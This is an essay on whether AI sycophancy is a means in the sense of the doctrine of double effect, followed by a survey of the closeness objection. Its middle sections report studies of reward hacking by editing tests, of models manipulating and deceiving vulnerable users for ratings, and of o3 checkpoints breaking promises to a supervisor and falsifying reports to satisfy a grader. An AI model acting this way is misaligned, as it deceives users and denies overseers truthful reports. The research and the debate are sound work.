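*Consistency training* trains a model to respond the same way to related prompts, using the model's own outputs instead of human labels. It seems to need neither a detector nor an edited answer. In one version, which suits sycophancy particularly well, the developer asks a question neutrally, records the model's answer, then trains it to give the same answer when the user suggests a wrong one. Another version trains the model's internal activity, instead of its words, to match on the two prompts. If the neutral answer is sound, the training should make the user's opinion irrelevant.

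Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven consistency training methods at the UK AI Security Institute. They first trained specific faults into models. For sycophancy, they used conversations in which the user always proposed the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant confirmed it. They then measured how often the models confirmed wrong answers before and after consistency training.

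Only 25% of the 174 runs reduced sycophancy. The method that matched answers raised it by 10.0 percentage points on average, and the one that matched internal activity raised it by 18.8. However, the same two methods cut reward hacking by 48.5 and 55.2 points, so the training was effective in general.

Africa and Mani attribute the difference from earlier, more encouraging studies to the starting models. Those studies used ordinary models, whose answers to neutral prompts were mostly free of sycophancy and so made good training targets. Africa and Mani started with models that were already sycophantic, and even their answers to neutral prompts often contained the sycophancy that training was supposed to remove. Sycophantic answers also followed a regular pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacks varied widely, which may be why consistency training preserved the sycophancy but disrupted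 the reward hacking.

Selecting answers also seems to have contributed. Sycophancy hardly changed when the researchers trained models on the models' own answers without scoring or selecting them, but it rose when they used a public reward model to select the answers. This fits the earlier account of how selecting high-scoring answers can amplify flattery, although these models had been made sycophantic on purpose.

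Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in Llama base models but left it almost unchanged, on average, in the versions Meta had already trained as assistants. Africa and Mani credit RLHF with this protection, but the assistant versions had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. They advise developers to reduce sycophancy by other means before using consistency training, and to test for it again afterwards.

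## Whether selected flattery is a means, and whose

Premise 5 says that whatever is present because it serves an objective is a means to that objective. But a means is always someone's or something's, and the premise does not say whose. Flattery might be a means for the training process, which raises the reward, or for the trained model, which might flatter in order to win approval. (What developers intend is a separate matter.)

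### Purposes that nobody had

Biologists say that the heart is for pumping blood without supposing that anyone designed it. The philosopher Larry Wright explained how this can be true in his 1973 article *Functions*, where he argued that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z and Z results from X being there. Animals have hearts because pumping kept their ancestors alive, not because hearts thump, so the heart's function is pumping rather than thumping.

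By the same reasoning, flattery has the function of winning approval if it exists because it wins approval, which is what premise 4 claims. Premise 4 therefore almost implies a version of premise 5, even if nobody ever wanted flattery. A hitchhiker trait has no such function, however common training has made it.

Wright's definition counts too many effects as functions, as Christopher Boorse pointed out in 1976. In his example, a hose in a laboratory leaks chlorine, and the scientist who notices the leak passes out before mending it. The leak continues because it knocked the scientist out, so on Wright's definition, knocking out scientists would be its function. Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), avoids this result by requiring a history of copying. On her account, a thing has a *proper function* if earlier things of its kind had an effect that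 helped to get them copied. The leak wasn't copied from earlier leaks, so it has no proper function.

On Millikan's account, a thing's function depends on its history, so it can have a function it fails to perform. Hardly any sperm fertilise an egg, but fertilising eggs is still their function. Similarly, a flattering reply could have the function of winning approval even if it irritates its reader, or if the model writes it long after training has ended.

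Rewarding a model's response makes similar responses more likely, but the response does not copy itself as a gene does. Justin Garson argued in 2017 that copying is unnecessary, and that it is enough for some members of a population to be retained over others because of what they do. His version covers habits learned by trial and error, and fits reward training more naturally than one that requires copying.

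Flattery that began before reward training can also acquire a function. Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 1994 that functions should explain why a trait has lasted in the recent past, whatever its origin. The models Yang and colleagues studied were already sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning, but reward could still give their flattery a function if the flattery would otherwise have declined.

The function of flattery might be to raise the score, though, rather than to please anyone. A reward model can learn to give high scores to agreement in general, even if raters favoured it only when the user was right. Agreement with false beliefs would then spread because it scored well, although no rater had ever approved of it.

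### What an intention adds to a function

A trait can have a function without anyone intending it. Thorns are for keeping animals away, but neither the rose nor evolution plans to hurt anyone. The doctrine of double effect separates the terror bomber from the tactical bomber by their plans, so a function alone does not bring a trait under the doctrine. Selected purposes may be real purposes, as Millikan would agree, but a purpose that belongs to nobody gives nobody anything to excuse, and the conclusion in premise 6 is about excuses.

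In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman used the two bombers to work out what intending a means involves. He found three marks of it:

- **It poses problems to solve.** The terror bomber has to work out how to kill the civilians, for instance which bombs to use and when to drop them.
- **It rules out conflicting plans.** If he is also considering a troop movement that would cause the civilians to be evacuated, he has to give up one plan or the other.
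- **It guides effort.** He keeps track of where the civilians are, and if they move, he changes his target.

The tactical bomber expects the same deaths, but they play none of these roles. He doesn't work out how to cause them, he can order the troop movement, and he doesn't adjust his plan if the civilians leave.

Training most resembles the terror bomber in how it adjusts to results. If flattering answers stop scoring well, later updates make them rarer, and if a new style of praise scores better, later updates make it more common. But training adjusts only to the reward. The policy-gradient update contains a score and the probability of a response, with no term for flattery, whereas the terror bomber tracks the deaths themselves because his plan depends on them.

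When a developer penalises the flattery that a detector recognises, subtler flattery can take its place. This can also look like problem-solving, as when a planner finds one road blocked and takes another, but the subtler kind spreads only because the model happened to write some of it and it scored well. The training algorithm never takes flattery as a goal and works out how to achieve it.

Nothing in training corresponds to ruling out conflicting plans. One batch of updates can reinforce both a reply that praises a story's ending and a reply that criticises it, as long as both score above the baseline. Someone who intended to praise the ending would have to reject the critical reply.

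For the training process, then, flattery can be a means only in the sense of having a function.

### A definition that could apply to a model

A trained model is a better candidate for having intentions, because it responds to its circumstances and often reasons in writing before it answers. The test from Ward and colleagues described earlier, which guarantees an outcome and asks whether the agent still has reason to act, has a formal version. An agent that follows policy π intends a set of outcomes Y, in a set of circumstances W, if there is an alternative policy π′ for which

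E[utility under π] ≤ E[utility under π′, with Y fixed in W as π would have made it]

The last condition is that no smaller Y or W satisfies the inequality. This excludes side effects, because an outcome that could be dropped from Y without changing the result was not part of the reason for acting.

Their main example is a recommender system that earns 1 when a user watches something and 0 otherwise. Half the users like comedy and half like drama. The system can recommend a comedy, a drama or an addictive programme that everyone watches. If it always recommends the addictive programme, it earns 1 on average. Always recommending comedy would earn 0.5, because the drama fans would not watch. But if the drama fans were guaranteed to watch whatever the system recommended, always recommending comedy would also earn 1, and the addictive programme would lose its advantage. The system therefore intends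 to make the drama fans watch. The same comparison with always recommending drama shows that it also intends to make the comedy fans watch. Some users may also fall asleep with the app running, which counts as watching. The system does not intend that, because no recommendation would change it.

Nobody can look up a language model's utility function, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version, which tests whether the behaviour changes when the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that chooses the best policy in every altered situation and changes its policy only for a strict gain. They argue that GPT-4 comes close enough to this for the test to be useful. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help, but it recommended the aspirin once the user added that an ambulance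 was already on its way. This suggests that getting the user to seek help was a reason for the first answer.

But the test can give the wrong answer, because it is hard to guarantee an outcome in a conversation without changing anything else. GPT-4 also translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. A more likely explanation is that the added sentence, which named the explosive, made the danger obvious.

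The test for flattery would be to guarantee approval for a blunt answer and see whether the flattery stops. Bhattacharjee and colleagues came close to this by varying how open users seemed to disagreement, and found much less inappropriate agreement with the more open users. Under the definition, we would expect this result if the models agreed in order to please, since an open-minded user may like a correction just as much as agreement. But a model that had simply acquired a habit of agreeing with touchy people would produce the same result.

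### Habits and aims

Alex Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that habit should be the default explanation. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reinforce a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computation was active at the time, which was about rubbish and bins. The robot might later learn what the button does, but that would not make it want to press the button, because training never strengthened thoughts about the button. On this view, reward shapes a model without becoming its goal, so training on approval might leave a model with a tendency to agree with confident people but no concern for ratings.

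A model can earn reward for one thing and aim at another, as an experiment with the video game CoinRun shows. The agent earned reward for collecting a coin, which during training always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of the trained agent, it carried on to the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for the agent's behaviour. Yet on Wright's account, running to the right had the function of getting the coin, because training reinforced it for getting the coin. An agent trained with the same reward, but with the coin in many different places, did aim at the coin and changed course to collect it.

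Turner claimed only that training does not inevitably make a model value reward, which leaves open that it could. His argument is also weaker for a model that has already learned about training, as language models do from pre-training text about reward models and graders. If a model sometimes reasons about what a grader will score highly, and that reasoning leads to a better score, the update strengthens the reasoning along with the answer, so training reinforces thoughts about the button too.

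### Users who can be won over

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained versions of a small Llama model directly on approval. The models talked with users simulated by another language model, which then rated the conversations. The settings included therapy-like chats, help with bookings and political questions. Over repeated rounds of training, the models learned to manipulate and deceive users reliably when this won good ratings, for example by encouraging someone to return to a harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

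A policy can single out vulnerable users without any plan, even though this looks like planning, because the earlier formula for the best policy reweights the responses to each prompt separately. Suppose 5% of a base policy's answers are manipulative, and manipulation adds 1 point to the reward with vulnerable users and subtracts 1 point with everyone else. At β = 4, the share of manipulative answers rises to 74% for vulnerable users and falls to 0.1% for the rest. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the overall rate falls from 5% to 1.6%, so a developer who checked only the average would conclude that training had made the model safer.

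When Williams and colleagues had models reason in writing, training tended to produce motivated reasoning, in which the model presented the harmful answer as good for the user, rather than open plans to win a better rating. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what causes an answer, but this result fits learned habits at least as well as an aim of winning approval. The models of 2024 were also much weaker than today's and had less of the training that might teach a model to think about its grader.

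### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims for a good grade behaves identically to one that aims to do what they want. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents the grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards.

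The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy of a model was trained on documents in which the automatic grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. A second copy was trained on documents with these preferences reversed. The team then measured how much more often the first copy used single quotation marks than the second. The opposing preferences matter because a model that learned only the grader's preference might infer that everyone else shared it. The documents never described AI models following either preference, so the models had no examples of that behaviour to imitate.

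Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints, versions of the model saved at successive stages of a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three features of coding style, six pairs of authorities and two directions of disagreement. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional European law, though the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. Behaviour changed comparatively little in disputes that did not involve the grader.

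They then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
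|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader rewarded. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

Some of the written reasoning also shows Bratman's marks of intention. In one transcript, a late checkpoint recalled that leadership treated broken promises as failures, and considered reporting honestly that it couldn't finish. It rejected this because the grader's tests would fail, and decided to make the promise and use the tool anyway. The false promise solved a problem, and the aim of passing the tests ruled out an honest report. Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But the reasoning in it is much closer to the terror bomber's planning than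 anything in a policy update is.

Reward training that teaches cheating seems to strengthen this tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on coding tasks, which the models learned to pass by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues gave these models the same kind of documents and measured how far one feature of their coding style shifted towards the grader's preference. The average shift was 86 percentage points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 15 and 2 points.

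### From graders to users

The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and it may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it by comparing versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. That could mean Olmo is not a reward-seeker, or that the documents did not work on it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their own documents many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret.

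In Yang and colleagues' tests, OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose markedly during the same kind of training. If the replication is right, agreement can increase substantially without any sign that the model is learning to seek reward.

A model might also care about its grader in some situations and not in others. Højmark and colleagues suggest that the same model could rely on simple habits for pleasing users in ordinary chat, and reason explicitly about graders in tasks that resemble its training. An experiment at Anthropic, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, is consistent with this. Researchers trained a version of Claude on the most exploitable tasks they could find. It cheated on graded tasks but still refused requests such as help with a terrorist plot. It stopped refusing them only when the prompt said that it would be graded and a grader was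 clearly visible. People asking about their short stories rarely mention a grader, so flattery in those chats may come from habit.

The method also worked least well on the kind of model that most resembles a flatterer. To check it, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a different party: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but on three of four coding tests the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to a bias already present in the original model. The method will be difficult to use on flattery until someone shows that it can recognise a model that aims to please users.

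Even clear evidence that a flattering model has an aim would not show what the aim is. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that fit training equally well. The model might aim to please the user, or it might aim for a high score and please the user as a means to it. The two aims would lead to different behaviour if a user enjoyed praise that the grader penalised.

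### Why varied training might turn a habit into an aim

Praising stories is useful only when someone shares a story, whereas working out what the grader wants is useful in almost every task. *Physics of RL* uses this difference to explain why more varied training might favour reward-seeking. In its toy model, improvement on one task partly transfers to others. If reasoning about the grader helps on average and transfers at least as well as task-specific skills, it eventually dominates as tasks are added. Apollo Research's Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that van der Weij and colleagues published in December 2026, leads to a similar prediction. For the same total computation, more varied training should favour strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

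Varying the coin's position in CoinRun helped because it made the habit of running right fail. Varying the tasks would not remove reward-seeking in the same way. A model that correctly works out what each grader rewards scores well on every graded task, so adding more of them never shows whether it is seeking reward or pursuing the intended goal.

The prediction depends on assumptions that may not hold. The toy model assumes that improving at tasks by reasoning about the grader does not improve performance without such reasoning, or the reverse, which its author considers unrealistic. Readers of the post added that habits suited to a particular task may be easier to learn, and that arithmetic also transfers widely but is not a form of reward-seeking. Varied training might therefore produce general competence instead of an interest in grades. If the prediction is right, a model that began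 flattering users out of habit could later do it to raise its score, and users might notice no change.

### Which kind of means flattery is

The evidence supports calling flattery a means in the functional sense, but only for the part that reward explains. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues varied only the reward, that part was about 3 percentage points of a flattery rate of nearly 40%. The rest may have come from earlier training, and this experiment gives no reason to say that it exists to win approval.

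There is much less evidence that models flatter deliberately, as a way to get reward. Højmark and colleagues show that a model can choose dishonest actions because of what it believes a grader rewards, so it is no longer far-fetched that a model could flatter for the same reason. But they did not test flattery, and habit would explain the results of the studies that did equally well.

Researchers could adapt this method to settle the question. One copy of a model would learn from documents that graders reward blunt criticism while users prefer praise, and another would learn the reverse. If the copy that learned graders reward praise flattered more, it would be doing so for the sake of its score. If the copy that learned users prefer praise flattered more, it would be doing so to please them. If the two flattered equally often, and researchers had confirmed that both recalled the documents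 while answering, habit would be the better explanation.

For now, premise 5 is defensible if "means" refers to a function, but unproven if it refers to something the model intends. A function alone doesn't justify the step to premise 6, because the doctrine of double effect judges people by what they intend, and a function can exist without intent, as with the thorns that plants evolved.

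## The closeness objection to the doctrine of double effect

Whether the doctrine of double effect permits an act depends partly on what the agent intends, so its defenders need to distinguish intended harms from those the agent only foresees. This is often easy, but the closeness objection concerns cases where the harm is almost inseparable from something the agent admits to intending. In these cases, careful wording seems enough to make a killing count as a side effect.

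### The conditions of double effect

The doctrine goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. Augustine had held that killing in private self-defence was wrong because it came from excessive self-love. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aquinas thought it could be permissible, because one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. A person who fights off an attacker may intend to save their own life without intending the attacker's death. But if they use more force than they need, the killing is wrong despite the good intention.

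Later Catholic writers turned this reasoning into a set of conditions. In Joseph Mangan's version of 1949, a person may do something that they expect to have both a good and a bad effect if:

1. the act itself is good, or at least morally neutral;
2. the person intends the good effect and not the bad one;
3. the bad effect is not what produces the good one;
4. there is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

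The traditional illustration compares two operations. In the first, a hysterectomy, a surgeon removes the cancerous uterus of a pregnant woman, knowing that the fetus will die. Removing the uterus stops the cancer, and the death of the fetus contributes nothing to that. In the second, a craniotomy, surgeons once crushed the skull of a fetus whose head could not pass through the birth canal, so that they could deliver the body and save the mother. Catholic moralists traditionally permitted the hysterectomy and prohibited the craniotomy.

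Under the fourth condition, causing a harm can be wrong even when the harm is a genuine side effect. A doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if the only aim is to relieve the pain. Many defenders also include a duty to minimise the harm. Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that people who cause harm as a side effect must try to reduce it, even if they have to accept some extra risk or give up some of the benefit. An army that bombs a munitions factory from a safe height, when flying lower would spare the houses nearby, fails this standard even if it never intended to hit the houses.

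Traditional Catholic teaching absolutely forbids killing an innocent person as a means. Many recent philosophers defend a comparative version of the doctrine, in which causing harm as a means requires a stronger justification than causing it as a side effect. The closeness objection applies to both versions because both depend on the distinction between means and side effects.

### The explorers and the seemingly dead civilians

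Philippa Foot raised the problem in 1967 with a story about cave explorers, which *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) quotes at length. The explorers have let a fat man lead the way out, and he is stuck in the mouth of the cave with the others behind him. Flood water is rising, and they have a stick of dynamite. In one version his head is inside the cave, so he will drown with the rest if they do nothing. In the other his head is outside, and rescuers will eventually free him.

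Foot imagined the explorers claiming that the man's death would be only a foreseen consequence, because they didn't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". She thought that defenders of double effect would rightly reject this excuse, but would find it hard to say why. If anything very close to what we aim at counts as part of our aim, she asked, what is the criterion of closeness? The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had already said something similar about the craniotomy. Strictly speaking, crushing the fetus's skull saves the mother, and the fetus's death is a further result.

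The explorers' excuse does well on the tests of intention described earlier. If the man were certain to die whatever they did, they would still have a reason to light the fuse, because his body would still block the exit. If something else were certain to blow him to pieces, they would have no reason to light it. By that test they intend to blow him to pieces but not to kill him. Bratman's three marks of intention give much the same result. In *Niebezpieczne związki* ("Dangerous Connections"), a survey of the debate, Chyrowicz (2023) reports the criticism that the explorers place and size the charge to clear the exit, would happily take another way out, and would call for help if the man survived.

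Jonathan Bennett found a similar excuse for the terror bomber, who kills civilians to break the enemy's will. The bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the enemy surrenders. If they came back to life after the war, his plan would still have worked. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, adds a more realistic version in which the civilians hide in deep shelters without their government knowing and come out after the surrender. So the bomber can say he intends only that the civilians seem dead, and that their deaths are a side effect.

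### The dilemma

On a narrow reading of intention, people intend only what is strictly necessary for their ends. McMahan points out that a victim's death is very rarely necessary. Even a murderer who wants an inheritance needs only for the relevant people to believe the victim is dead. Almost any killer could then claim that the death was a side effect, and the doctrine would hardly restrict anyone.

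The alternative is to say that people also intend whatever is "too close" to what they strictly intend. On this view, the man's death is too close to his being in pieces, and the civilians' deaths are too close to their seeming dead. But the view needs a rule for what counts as too close. Without one, philosophers could call a harm "close" whenever they already thought the act wrong, and the doctrine would no longer explain why it was wrong.

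The rule must not include too much, either. McMahan describes someone whose only defence against a murderous attacker is to fire a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas say the defender may intend only to stop the attacker, while knowing that the flames will kill him. But if killing civilians is too close to making them seem dead, killing the attacker seems too close to stopping him. A rule strict enough to forbid terror bombing may therefore also forbid the self-defence that the doctrine was first meant to permit.

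Bennett tried several candidates for the rule. FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, explains why the most obvious ones fail in another of Foot's examples, in which the driver of a runaway trolley turns it away from five people and onto a side track, where it kills one. Most defenders of double effect regard this death as a side effect.

One possible test of closeness is whether the agent produces both effects in a single act. But this would make the trolley death intended, because the driver turns the trolley and kills the person on the side track by moving one lever. Another test is whether the effect is bound to follow. That would also make the trolley death intended, along with the deaths in the hysterectomy case and in many attacks on military targets. A third test is whether the means logically entails the effect. This includes too little.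 Even crushing someone's skull doesn't logically entail their death, since a miracle could restore the skull without contradiction.

Bennett eventually settled on a looser idea, that two effects are too close if an ordinary person can't conceive of producing one without the other. Chyrowicz reports a counterexample in which an air force bombs an arms depot beneath an inhabited building. We can easily imagine some residents surviving, yet their deaths still seem very close to the destruction of the building. People also differ in what they find inconceivable.

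### When the means already amounts to the harm

FitzPatrick's own rule depends on whether the means causes the harm or constitutes it. When the driver turns the trolley, its change of direction causes a death further down the line. The explosion in the cave destroys the man's body, and his death consists in that destruction rather than resulting from it. FitzPatrick compares this to aiming at a spot on a target, which nobody can do without aiming at the target. The explorers therefore intend the death, and so does a surgeon who crushes a skull.

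The rule avoids the problem with single acts by comparing states of affairs, such as the trolley being on the side track and the person there being dead. The driver performs one act, but it brings about two distinct states of affairs, and the first merely causes the second.

FitzPatrick tests the rule on several harder cases:

- **A knife wound.** A woman cuts an attacker to distract him while she escapes, knowing that he will probably bleed to death the next day. The cut on Monday and the death on Tuesday are separate events, so she can intend the cut without intending the death.
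- **Area bombing.** A pilot destroys a whole district to kill one militant. Destroying a district constitutes destroying the people in it, so the pilot can't claim to have aimed only at the militant. FitzPatrick still thinks this is usually less bad than terror bombing, because the pilot has no use for the civilians' deaths.
- **A failing grade.** Under a university's rules, a student with an F loses financial aid. Here the grade constitutes the loss, yet a teacher who dislikes the rule seems able to intend the one without the other. FitzPatrick therefore limits the account to natural relations and leaves out those that exist only because other people have made a rule.

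Under the final form of the rule, a harm is too close if the agent knows that the means naturally constitutes it. FitzPatrick accepts that some cases will be unclear, but thinks we can still draw the distinction, just as we can tell day from night even though there is dusk.

The hysterectomy is the most awkward case for this account. FitzPatrick says that removing the uterus causes the death of the fetus but does not constitute it, because the uterus and the fetus are different things. But a district and its residents are different things too, and he says that destroying the district constitutes destroying the residents. Chyrowicz raises a similar doubt, that removing the uterus seems to constitute the death of a fetus too young to survive outside the womb. FitzPatrick could reply that a bomb destroys the residents themselves, while the operation only takes away what the fetus needs to live.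 He would then need to explain why that difference matters when the death is equally certain and almost as quick.

Suppose the explorers use a smaller charge of dynamite, which throws the man clear of the cave in one piece, and he dies of his injuries an hour later. The reasoning about the knife wound implies that his death is now a separate event, so the explorers no longer intend it. They still intend to injure him badly, and FitzPatrick stresses that an unintended death may be wrong for other reasons, but it is odd that their excuse should improve because he took longer to die.

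### Using people for a purpose

*Actions, intentions, and consequences* (Quinn, 1989) tries to avoid the question of closeness by asking whether the agent intends to involve the victims in something that harms them, rather than whether the agent intends the harm. In *direct agency*, the agent involves people in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose, and they are harmed at least partly as a result. In *indirect agency*, the agent either does not intend to involve the victims in this way, or does, but their intended involvement does not contribute to their harm. On this view, harm through direct agency needs a stronger justification.

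This answers both of the original excuses. The explorers can't deny that they mean to involve the man in an explosion, or that the explosion harms him. The terror bomber can't deny that he means his bombs to hit the civilians, even if he only needs them to seem dead. The tactical bomber, by contrast, has no use for the civilians near his target. Quinn thinks this difference matters for a broadly Kantian reason. Direct agents presume that their victims are available for the agents' own purposes, which is offensive in itself and adds to the wrong of the harm.

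Fischer and colleagues argue that the closeness problem recurs in another form. In their example, Jack wants to be alone with Mary in a library, but Sam is there too. To get Sam to leave, Jack makes up a story about music at a coffeehouse. He knows that drunk drivers are racing in the area and that Sam will be killed on the way, and he is. This is direct agency, because Jack deliberately gets Sam out of the library for his own purposes and Sam dies as a result. But Sam's death is of no use to Jack, and in that respect Jack resembles the tactical bomber, although what he does is plainly wrong.

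Quinn could exclude Jack by requiring that the harm come from exactly the part of the victim's involvement that serves the agent, but this would also exclude the terror bomber. Jack needed Sam to be out of the library, which isn't what killed Sam, and the bomber needed the civilians to seem dead, which isn't what killed them. To include the terror bomber and leave out Jack, Quinn has to say how close the useful part of the involvement must be to the harm, which is the question he hoped to avoid.

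Fischer and colleagues also doubt that the distinction has the moral weight Quinn gives it. Suppose a bomb is beside some valuable books. In one case we send Mary, who knows nothing about the bomb, to carry it away, and it kills her. In another we carry it away ourselves, leave it on the table where she is working and run, and it kills her. On Quinn's view the first case should be harder to justify, because it involves direct agency and the second indirect, but Fischer and colleagues find the two equally bad. This is less damaging than the case of Jack and Sam, because Quinn's supporters could say that using Mary as a tool is an additional wrong.

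McMahan attacks Quinn's restriction of the theory's stricter standard to acts that would violate a right whatever the agent intended. Quinn added the restriction because summoning someone for jury duty deliberately involves them in something that limits their freedom, yet nobody thinks it needs a special excuse. McMahan imagines a nephew who asks his rich uncle to go out in a storm and close the car windows, hoping that lightning will strike him. The chance is one in a million, but the lightning does strike him. Asking someone to close a car window violates no right, so Quinn's stricter standard doesn't apply, even though the nephew's intention seems to be what makes the act terrible.

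Another test of Quinn's theory is a case he attributes to David Lewis. A bomber knows that enemy leaders will watch a city from far away and will give up when they see the explosion, which comes an instant before anyone dies. Quinn replied that this bomber still intends to involve the civilians, because he means to explode bombs over them. FitzPatrick changes the case so that this reply no longer works. The bomber wants a government to think its people are dead, so he chooses a city they have secretly left. At the last minute he learns that they have returned, and he bombs the city anyway. He was ready to bomb it without them there, so their involvement serves no purpose of his, and Quinn has to call this indirect agency. FitzPatrick thinks the case should be classed with terror bombing, and that this requires some idea of closeness.

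### When the means is bad enough already

In 2011, Ralph Wedgwood answered the objection by defending a comparative version of double effect. As Chyrowicz describes it, there is a stronger reason against an act if the agent intends a bad state of affairs than if the same state is an unintended effect. The explorers intend to blow a man to pieces, which is already a bad state of affairs, so their intention is bad whether or not it includes his death.

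Wedgwood replaces the question of what is close to the means with the question of whether the means is bad, and gives two conditions for badness. A morally good person who knows what usually follows from such a state of affairs would regard it as bad news, and things must actually turn out roughly as badly as that person would expect. A trolley hitting someone meets the first condition because people struck by trolleys usually suffer serious injuries, but a trolley changing tracks does not, because usually nothing bad follows.

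The test also seems to work for Bennett's bomber. If we heard that a city full of people seemed dead, we would take it as terrible news, because people who seem dead usually are. In this case they are dead, so the bomber's intention is bad even if he intended only the appearance.

Whether news is good or bad can depend on how much of it we hear. News that a trolley has moved to a side track is neutral, but it becomes bad if we learn that a worker is stuck there. Likewise, news of a successful cancer operation is good until we learn that the patient was pregnant. Nelkin and Rickless, among others, object that Wedgwood's test could therefore imply that the trolley driver and the surgeon intend bad states of affairs too.

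Wedgwood can answer that the driver intends only that the trolley change tracks, and that the worker's presence is no part of the intention. But the explorers could likewise say that they intend only to clear the exit, and that the presence of a living person in it is no part of their intention. To rule out this reply, Wedgwood has to say how fully we should describe what an agent intends. The explorers do have to take account of the man's body when they plan the explosion, whereas the driver doesn't have to take account of the worker. This difference is real, but it comes from the structure of the two plans, not from whether the news is bad.

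### Whether the doctrine needs a rule for closeness

In *So Close, Yet So Far* (2015), Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless reviewed the proposed solutions and concluded that all of them fall short. They had defended the doctrine itself a year earlier in *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014). Their objections, several of which Chyrowicz reports, are mostly that a proposal draws the line in the wrong place or is too vague to draw one. For example, Delaney, in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, ties together effects that we feel to be close. Nelkin and Rickless think this leaves it just as unclear which effects an agent can leave out of an intention.

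They also criticize Alison Hills, who argued in 2007 that the explorers probably do intend to kill. A man who survived such an explosion would be in a terrible state, so most people in their position would want to make sure that he died. But by the same reasoning, a compassionate surgeon performing the craniotomy has a reason to intend the fetus's death that a callous one lacks, so the doctrine would judge the kinder surgeon more harshly.

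Nelkin and Rickless also criticised T. A. Cavanaugh, who avoids calling the craniotomy an intentional killing. Cavanaugh says the surgeon intends to inflict a serious physical injury on an innocent being, which is enough to make the operation wrong. They object that he never explains why the surgeon can't intend to crush the skull without also intending to kill. Joshua Stuchlik's *The Closeness Problem for Double Effect* (2017) defends Cavanaugh's position against them.

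The advantage of Cavanaugh's approach is that if a grave injury is bad enough for the doctrine to apply, nobody has to prove that the explorers also intended a death. But a critic can make the same excuse about the injury. The surgeon might say that the aim was only to change the shape of the skull, and that the injury was a side effect. The approach also doesn't help with Lewis's bomber, who needs an explosion in the sky and not an injury to anyone.

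Stuchlik went further in *The Closeness Problem* (2021), a chapter of the book *Intention and Wrongdoing*, arguing that critics have exaggerated the problem and that the doctrine needs no rule for closeness. According to John Schwenkler's review of the book, Stuchlik accepts that intentions can be very narrow but denies that this leads to the absurd result about the bomber. He also uses real and imagined cases to show that people rely on a narrow idea of intention when they think seriously about morality. Schwenkler had considered the closeness problem a very serious challenge, but after reading the chapter he thought it was probably spurious.

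In *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?*, Lee (2025) finds that philosophers have raised different versions of the objection without paying enough attention to how they differ. Lee argues that the strongest version may be a dilemma that combines two of them, and that nobody has yet solved it. Chyrowicz also considers the debate deadlocked, and suggests that the cases may be too different for any single principle to cover. It may be better to judge at least some of them individually, as Aquinas did with self-defence.

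Part of the difficulty is that philosophers test each rule against their sense of what an agent obviously intended, and that sense may depend on their moral views. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say someone caused a result intentionally if they disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with a driver who turns a trolley onto a worker to save a rare wildflower. Someone might say that this driver intended the death, but that a driver who did the same to save five people did not, even though the death doesn't help either driver achieve their goal. If such judgments are common, people may call the explorers' excuse absurd partly because they already think blowing the man up is wrong.

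### Harms that cause the end and harms that come with the means

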